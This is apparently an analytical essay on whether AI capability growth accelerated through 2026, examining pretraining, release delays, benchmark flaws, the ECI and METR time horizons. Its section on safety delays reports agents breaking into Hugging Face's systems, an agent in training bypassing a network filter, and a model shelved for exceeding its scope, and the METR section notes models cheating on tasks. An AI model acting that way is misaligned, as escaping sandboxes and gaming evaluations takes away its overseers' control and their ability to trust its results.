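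Pretraining did start to improve again in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to earlier investment. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", though a launch page is advertising. When GPT-5.5 came out in April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the result of two years of research, The Decoder reported. If that research included pretraining, OpenAI was working on a better base model during most of the period when its released base models barely improved.

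None of this shows how large the new runs were. A lower loss can also come from better text or better methods, and Raschka says he would still like to see OpenAI's curve plotted against training compute. An outside guess that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations is based on the company's total supply of chips, not on any disclosure about the run. In 2025, Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027. There is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining got better in 2026. It probably also got larger, since the company had over four times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as a year before, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

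### Other reasons for delay

Sales of current models help pay for later ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, and it spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for research, training and internal use.

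Anthropic didn't urgently need this money. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, so the cash alone would cover about 15 months of payments. A company in this position needs products that sell, however good its next model is likely to be. The contracts are only weak evidence that Anthropic expects high returns on pretraining, because the same chips can serve customers.

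Competition pushes companies to release something soon, which favours whatever improvement is ready first. OpenAI could have waited another year for a larger GPT-5, but it might have lost many programmers to Anthropic by then. A year later Anthropic had a similar problem. Its revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz considers this disappointing and links it partly to several Claude models that people disliked and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. He also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, which gives it a competitive reason to keep chips away from customers. Competition also discourages companies from holding back a finished model that is both better and affordable to serve. When competition delays the next generation, it is probably because other improvements produce benefits sooner.

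Some delays happen because a laboratory is waiting for data centres. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 35 per cent of that speed, it would do about 3 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 330,000 H100s for that long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. The run would have taken up about 85 per cent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024, but only about 20 per cent a year later. You's estimate of OpenAI's stock at the start of 2025 was somewhat higher, but You thought that tying up even half of it for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed chips for customers and experiments. Few sites could have housed the whole run either. A delay of this kind is not evidence that the returns to larger runs are good or poor,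 since the company has not yet tried one.

Safety concerns can delay both training and release. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

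The shelving is the clearest example of a company holding back a finished model for reasons other than weak ability. But the delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The decision may also have been partly commercial, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product. Unlike the shelving, which hid progress OpenAI had already made, the training pauses reduced progress itself.

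### What would tell the explanations apart

If a new generation brings low returns, we would expect even a company with plenty of chips and no urgent deadline to decline to train a larger model, or to train one that is barely better despite good post-training. We would also expect the company to start moving chips from research to customers. In 2025, OpenAI gave customers a larger share of its compute, but its total compute grew so fast that it still used more for research than the year before, and its base models then improved. Anthropic shifted compute from customers towards research.

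If post-training only offered better returns for a while, pretraining should stall during that time and recover once the returns from the two converge. Epoch AI predicted this before it happened, so the improvement in 2026 is stronger evidence than it would be if the explanation had come afterwards. The case would be weaker if the new base models turned out to have used no more compute than GPT-4.5, because better methods or data would then explain the recovery.

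If companies are keeping more capable models back, dated tests of those models should show scores well above those of any model on sale at the time, and the scores of released models should later jump to match. A company's claim to have a better model isn't enough evidence. Before Orion was released, outsiders imagined that it too was a much stronger model, but it turned out to be a modest improvement.

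Public releases nearly always lag somewhat behind the best existing models. If Epoch AI's dates are right, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4.5 about five months before customers could use it. Mowshowitz notes that by November 2026 OpenAI had an internal model with a clearly better base than GPT-6.2's. The public may also get a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs, or a version limited to brief reasoning because long answers cost too much.

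A changing delay between finishing a model and releasing it distorts the apparent rate of progress, while a constant one only keeps the public frontier behind the laboratory's. If the delay grows from two months to six over a year, the public will see only eight months of progress in that year. If it shrinks back to two months over the next year, the public will see sixteen months of progress. The apparent pace would double even though the laboratory had improved at the same speed throughout. Distinguishing such a change in timing from a real acceleration requires dated results for unreleased models, such as those METR saw at Anthropic.

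## Which benchmark trends count as evidence

Benchmark scores are the most plentiful evidence about AI progress, and almost every chart shows them rising. A score can rise because a model has become more capable, but also because the answers leaked into its training text, the developer trained it on similar problems, or it was given more time and better tools than the older model.

A rise in scores is good evidence of growing underlying capability if it meets six conditions:

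- The models had not seen the problems or their solutions in training.
- The marking is sound, so right answers pass and wrong ones fail.
- Scores still have room to rise.
- Developers did not train their models for this particular test.
- Every model had the same running time, number of attempts and tools.
- Scores also rose in fields that developers were not trying to improve.

Hardly any benchmark meets all six, but we can often work out how much a failure matters. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a test's problems and has memorised the solutions to a random fifth of the test. It will score 52 per cent (the memorised fifth plus 40 per cent of the rest), so the leak adds 12 points. A leak of that size could explain a rise from 40 to 50 per cent, but not one from 40 to 90. Faulty marking limits how high a model can score without having seen the answer key. If a tenth of the key is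 wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 90 per cent, and a model that scores 95 has probably seen the key.

If capability means the most anyone could get out of a model, the older and newer models can use different tools, but the older one must also have the best tools available.

### Leaked answers and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified fails the first two conditions. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real open-source project, and the model has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. The projects are public, so the original programmers' fixes are on the web, where AI companies collect training text. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty tests that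 reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

At least 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, have faulty tests. If passing those tests required knowing the original fix, a model that didn't know the fixes could score at most about 84 per cent. The limit isn't exact, because some correct solutions will happen to pass a faulty test. But a model whose score rises from 80 to 88 per cent may have memorised more fixes without becoming a better programmer.

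The rise from GPT-4 Turbo's 2.8 per cent to GPT-5's 65 is much harder to dismiss. Faulty tests can only have lowered GPT-5's score. For leaks to explain the whole rise, GPT-5 would need to have memorised the fixes to more than 300 problems that GPT-4 Turbo had not. Better harnesses probably explain part of the rise. The benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence of a large improvement up to 2025, but poor evidence about the small differences between the best models since then. It was also a poor guide to other abilities. When Ho and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified scores to predict METR's time horizons, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average time horizon for every model.

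Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The following month, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* a wider Epoch AI initiative to audit benchmarks.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a small set of research-level mathematics problems, also had to be revised. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and it then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. But these scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

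The corrections explain little of the rise. In the worst case, 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to get right, which would leave 29 that a model could solve. The best model of July 2025 solved two or three, about 9 per cent of those 29, so the rise would have been from 9 to 98 per cent instead of from 5 to 98.

It's less clear that the problems were unseen. OpenAI commissioned the original FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to most of them. Open math problems avoid this weakness because nobody has a solution that could leak. OpenAI's newer models have begun to settle some of them, so leaks are unlikely to explain most of the improvement in mathematics.

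Scores on Tier 4 had plenty of room to rise in 2025 and now have almost none. They are therefore good evidence that mathematical ability rose steeply over those 14 months, but they can't show whether the rise has continued. Developers have also worked harder on mathematics than on most fields because a program can check the answers, so the scores are a poor guide to how much models have improved at other tasks, such as giving legal advice.

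### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, similar to small video games, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37 per cent, although it had scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's first test of reasoning, which uses still pictures.

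Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. On the same day, the foundation also gave Astra a score of 99.9 per cent using a different harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The lower score came from a standard harness that favours no company. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, which is the text it has in view as it works.

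The foundation uses Astra's 62.7 per cent to compare it with other models. The 99.9 per cent is a better estimate of what Astra can do with good support, but Opus 5 didn't have that support when it scored 30.2 per cent. If a chart ran from 30.2 to 99.9, 37 points of the apparent improvement would come from Astra's harness.

Even the fair comparison is limited, because from March onwards developers knew what the puzzles were like and could train their models on similar ones. The rise to 62.7 per cent shows that models can learn to do this kind of task, which is a real gain in ability, but Astra might still do no better than its predecessors on the next unfamiliar test.

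A rise in a benchmark score is easier to interpret when the better model also uses fewer resources. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent in simulations at about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes. Longer running time doesn't explain the gain, though faster servers may explain some of the time saved. Token counts don't depend on server speed. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its own index with about a third as many output tokens and at about 40 per cent of the cost.

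WeirdML V2, with its five attempts and no outside tools, comes closest to a fixed budget. A model writes code for unusual machine-learning problems, and its score depends on how accurately the resulting program classifies data. Raw accuracy would flatter weak models, because random guesses are sometimes right, so Epoch AI adjusts it:

adjusted score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

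If guessing gives 10 per cent and the best possible accuracy is 90 per cent, a program that classifies half the data correctly gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. A program that does no better than guessing gets zero. The adjustment deals with a common marking problem, and limiting the number of attempts makes it harder to raise a score by spending more. The test's main weakness is that it covers only one type of programming.

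### How the ECI links tests

Benchmarks saturate too quickly for any single one to show whether progress has sped up over several years, which is why the ECI combines many. It assumes that each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and that the score depends on the difference between them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, a much weaker model scores close to 0, and a much stronger one scores close to 100. The slope, α, determines how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones.

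The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. Suppose three models took two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 12% |
| New | not tested | 50% |

We can set the easy test's difficulty at 0. The old model scored 50 per cent on it, so its capability is also 0. The middle model scored 88 per cent, which on the curve corresponds to a capability two units above the test's difficulty, so its capability is 2. It scored 12 per cent on the hard test, which puts it two units below that test's difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 4. The new model scored 50 per cent on the hard test, so its capability is also 4, four units above the old model's. We can also use the curve to estimate the missing scores. The new model should get 98 per cent on the easy test,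 and the old model should get 2 per cent on the hard test.

This calculation assumed the slopes were known. If the hard test had a slope of 2, a score of 12 per cent would put the middle model only one unit below the test's difficulty, and the new model's capability would be 3 instead of 4. One shared model isn't enough to estimate the slope, but two of different ability are. More shared models help average out errors.

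Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks. They excluded models with three or fewer scores. They then used a program to adjust the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They did not include release dates, so the method did not assume that newer models are better. Epoch AI's rescaled index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

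The index has most of the faults of the tests in it. Many of its scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, so it doesn't meet the condition of equal time and tools. Its weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice.

Perfect scores cause a further problem, because the curve approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it. With a slope of 1, a score of 99 per cent puts a model 4.6 units above a test's difficulty, while 99.9 per cent puts it 6.9 units above. The result can therefore depend on how a statistician treats a score of 100 per cent. The original method is not very sensitive to this choice, because it minimises errors in the scores themselves, where the gap between 99 and 99.9 per cent is small. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method. Barry (2026), in *Updating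 the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says it gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Within days Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, argued that the treatment of perfect scores affects the new version.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI has tested for an acceleration in two ways. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, it fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record on the index since December 2021. Of the 5,000 breakpoint dates it tried, 8 April 2024 fitted best, with the pace rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

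The evidence for a bend was moderate. A bent line will always fit at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI used two standard measures that penalise the extra flexibility. They favoured the bent line by factors of about 14 and 6. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for the rate of progress were 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 afterwards, and the speed-up could be from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve against the bent line, so this analysis can't show whether progress changed pace suddenly or gradually.

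In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight shapes of growth, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test. This is stricter than only checking how well a curve fits past data, because a very flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

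It found acceleration in three of its four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. For the other three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a sudden gain and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

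The agreement among three of the four measures is weaker evidence because the three aren't independent. The ECI and the mathematics index both use FrontierMath, for example, and Epoch AI notes that all three concentrate on mathematics and programming, which developers targeted. Progress may not have sped up in other areas. The WeirdML result isn't decisive either, because the data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models arrived, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

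The best-fitting breakpoint is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and its confidence interval ends slightly before the release. One explanation for this gap is that the two fitted lines had to meet. According to Epoch AI's more recent trend lines, reasoning models were 4.7 points ahead of non-reasoning models when they first appeared, and the two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A sudden jump in September can therefore look like a gradual bend that began months earlier.

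But reasoning models are probably not the whole explanation. In the same data, the best non-reasoning model scored 126.2 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 126.5 in February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) and 137.6 in February 2025 (GPT-4.5). The average gain of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models therefore combines almost no improvement in the first year with 11 points in the second.

The acceleration may partly have been a recovery. In the data for the breakpoint analysis, the best score rose from 109.0 with Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4, or about 13 points a year. If so, progress was fast up to GPT-4, stopped for a year and then became fast again, with only a small increase in the underlying pace. The early scores are too uncertain to confirm this. GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116, so the earlier pace could have been anywhere from 8 to 29 points a year. Epoch AI itself advises caution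 with scores from before 2023.

The data are fairly good evidence that the index rose faster after spring 2024 than in the year before it, but much weaker evidence that it rose faster than ever before.

### Is there another break in 2026?

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on this index had risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. The rise was nearly linear. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, compared with 162.0 on the trend line. Public models had therefore shown no sign of further acceleration on the index by that date, even though developers were increasingly using AI in their own research.

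The next two records were higher. The table compares them with the trend and with the range that Epoch AI gave a 90 per cent chance of containing the next record-setting model. The last row uses the forecast for 12 November, three days after the model's release.

| Model | Score | Trend | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 169 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
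| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 168.0 | 164.5–174.1 |

Astra was above the trend but well within the range. Fable 5.2 was at the very edge of the range, about five months ahead of the trend. Both scores come from the new Bayesian method, while the trend comes from the old method. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, switching methods moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, but even 1 point could put Fable 5.2 clearly inside or outside the range. They call its score notable but "just one data point".

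Later releases will show whether it was a one-off. If the old trend still holds, it won't reach 174 until about mid-April 2027, so we would expect only a few small new records before then. If the pace has really doubled, new records should keep arriving well above the old line. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling within two or three months when all models sped up and the data weren't too noisy. An acceleration at only one or two companies would take longer to detect. The method also raised many false alarms, so a few months of high scores would need closer examination before we treated them as proof.

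### Do developers train for the index?

The most serious objection to the index is that developers train their models for its benchmarks. They have a reason to, since they advertise their scores on well-known tests. Such training would raise the index even if the models improved at little else. Ho and colleagues accept that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks without improving them across the board.

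Their main reply is that one number for each model's general capability predicts most of its scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions had an average R² of 0.81. If each company had optimised its models for a few tests, those models would do much better on them than on the rest, and a single number would predict their scores badly. The method also shows some specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

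This is a good reply to the charge that developers train for individual tests, but it fails if most of the tests share the same bias. If every company trained its models on problems with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consisted of such problems, one number would predict nearly all the scores, but it might measure only how good a model is at those problems. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and don't cover the full range of useful work.

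Evidence from outside the usual benchmarks is more limited, but it suggests that the gains extend beyond them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. These tasks are real work, but OpenAI made the estimates itself and many of the tasks involve programming. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office-type tasks, Artificial Analysis rated Astra about 90 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the Elo scale used in chess, which by the usual formula means winning about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. This is a clear improvement for models released two months apart, but less dramatic than the gains in mathematics.

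Factual knowledge seems to have improved less. Astra's score on AA-Omniscience rose sharply, mostly because its hallucination rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent. Its accuracy rose only modestly. Fewer false answers make a model more trustworthy but don't mean it has learned many more facts.

The index is therefore good evidence that capability has grown rapidly in mathematics, programming and similar work. It remains unclear whether capability has grown as fast in fields without checkable answers, and a higher ECI score alone isn't enough to tell.

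### Small models and the predictions to test

Small models help separate the effects of better methods from those of larger scale. Google's Gemma models are useful here because their size has changed little, from 27 to 31 billion parameters. The table compares their scores in Epoch AI's data with the best score of any model at the time.

| Model | Release | Score | Best score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
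| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | 130.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | 142.7 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | 158.6 | 16.2 |

The Gemma models gained about 11 points a year at almost constant size, while the frontier gained about 16. The Gemma gains must therefore have come mainly from better data, better training or longer reasoning rather than from more parameters. Some of this progress probably depended on distillation from larger models.

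The widening gap is also some evidence that the best models kept improving. If they had stopped, small models should have caught up as their developers copied the methods and learned from the large models' answers. In this series the small models fell further behind, but it is only one company's series, and Google may have cared more about making Gemma cheap to run than about keeping up.

Comparisons like this are most useful when people agree beforehand on what each view predicts. In the table below, "slow growth" means that most of the recent gains came from better products, more computation per question and training aimed at particular tests.

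| Evidence | If underlying capability is growing fast | If it is growing slowly |
|---|---|---|
| New hard tests | Each new generation does better than the last on its first attempt at an unfamiliar test | Every generation starts near zero, and scores rise only after developers have trained for the new format |
| Fields nobody targeted | Scores rise there too, perhaps after a delay | Scores barely move outside mathematics, programming and other checkable work |
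| Scores on a fixed budget | Scores keep rising with the same tokens, attempts and tools | Most of the gain disappears without extra running time or a better harness |
| Small against large models | Both improve, and small models stay well behind the best | Large models stall, and small ones close the gap |

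## What task time horizons show

Unlike percentage scores, time horizons have no ceiling, because a task can be any length. METR's chart of them is the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, AI Futures Project has called the benchmark behind the chart the best available for predicting when AI will become very capable.

### How METR measures a time horizon

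METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, who try to finish each task as quickly as they can. Nearly all the tasks come from these three fields, and a program can check the results. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task (1 × 4 = 2 × 2). For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

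METR uses a small practice set of tasks to choose a suitable harness and remove faults unrelated to the model's ability. The model then gets six attempts at each task in a larger set, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating and rescore them if necessary.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. For a task that takes people a time t, the curve gives:

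probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, and β determines how steeply it falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose an imaginary model attempts tasks of four lengths. A curve with h at two hours and β at 1 fits its results well:

| Task length for people | Model's success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
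| 15 minutes | 90% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 33% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 11% |

The 50 per cent horizon is two hours, although none of the tasks was that long. The curve reaches 80 per cent where (t/h)^β equals 0.25. With β at 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of two hours, or 30 minutes.

Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

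METR's contractors also start without background knowledge of the project, so they take longer than an employee who knows the code. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Its tasks are tidier than most paid work, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the whole result has to be good rather than just pass automatic tests.

### The series and its doubling time

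The table shows how the 50 per cent horizon has grown. The first four values come from METR's January 2026 results, and the last comes from press reports about a newer set of tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
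| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that task time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, which means they grew 3.3-fold a year. It also suggested that they doubled faster in 2024, every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this estimate rested on only six data points.

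Later estimates confirmed that growth was faster, but they depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set. Those rates imply roughly 17-fold and 10-fold growth per year, respectively. Switching tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different trends.

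In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. An error of this size has little effect on the trend. If the estimate for the last model in a two-year series fell by 20 per cent and the estimate for the first stayed the same, a doubling time of 89 days would lengthen to about 93.

Estimates of the doubling time since then have been close to four months. The latest, 3.6 months, comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on The Information's account of METR's November update. At that rate, time horizons still grow about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. If the reported figure is right, the slowdown had not begun by the autumn.

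METR's method treats each task's length as exactly known, even when only a few people finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these lengths in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by more than a factor of two in either direction.

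ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the estimated doubling time. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should. The chart would then understate recent models' horizons relative to those of older models, and so understate growth.

Another problem is that the same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

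Models crossed the easy stretch in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably exaggerates how much they improved in that period. The easy stretch can't explain the horizon's roughly twelvefold growth over the next year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, because all of that growth came above 30 minutes.

### Why the newest values are uncertain

A horizon is easiest to measure when a model succeeds at about half of the longer tasks. By early 2026, the best models were failing few of the available tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the month-old task set as "nearly saturated". In April, Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

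METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on a report in The Decoder, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. If horizons double every four months, going from 8.5 to 55 hours takes almost 11 months. The lengths of the hardest tasks are also uncertain, because in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

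With so few long tasks, one result can change the estimate a lot. Suppose β is 1 and the horizon depends only on five 16-hour tasks. A model that solves three of them has a horizon of 24 hours, and solving a fourth raises it to 64 hours.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, so we can't use the result to determine whether growth was speeding up or slowing down. METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours on this set of tasks is unreliable.

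On 20 November METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, or about 40 hours. If Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours, a rise to 40 in about half a year would fit a doubling time of roughly four months. However, the two values come from different sets of tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates.

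The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative tests and said the results did not surprise him. So the week-long horizon applies to work that a program can check, and it may be a poor guide to how well models can choose what to research.

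### An S-curve through the same data

Even accurate time horizons would not show whether growth is about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data support an S-curve as well as an exponential. They used the 15 models that had set records on METR's original tasks, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The inflection point of the best-fitting S-curve, where growth stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote.

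METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself, and this difference greatly affects the result. Suppose a curve is 20 per cent too low for two models, with horizons of 5 and 150 minutes. The errors are 1 minute and 30 minutes. Because the method squares errors, the second counts 900 times as much as the first. On a logarithmic scale they would count equally. The S-curve therefore mainly describes the few most recent models, and almost any error on the earlier ones has a negligible effect on its fit.

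Ge and colleagues' S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the comparison favors the S-curve because it uses the scale on which they fitted it, while METR fitted its exponential on a different scale. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and both curves were tested on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they want to show that existing forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

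Later models provide a better test. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the paper's data, had already reached 4 hours 50 minutes on those tasks, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That figure is from the larger task set, but raising the ceiling in proportion to GPT-5's increase on that set brings it to only about seven hours.

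The simple S-curve was therefore wrong about the near future. Forecasters who expected fast growth also underestimated it. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits a METR employee's January forecast that time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was halfway to that figure by February.

Ge and colleagues also propose a second model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for base models and one for the reasoning abilities that developers have added since o1. Its inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress from base models began to level off just as reasoning became the main source of gains, so the combined curve looked exponential.

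This fits part of the evidence from pretraining. OpenAI's log-perplexity barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while reasoning models made large gains. But log-perplexity then fell steeply in 2026, when the base curve should have been flattening.

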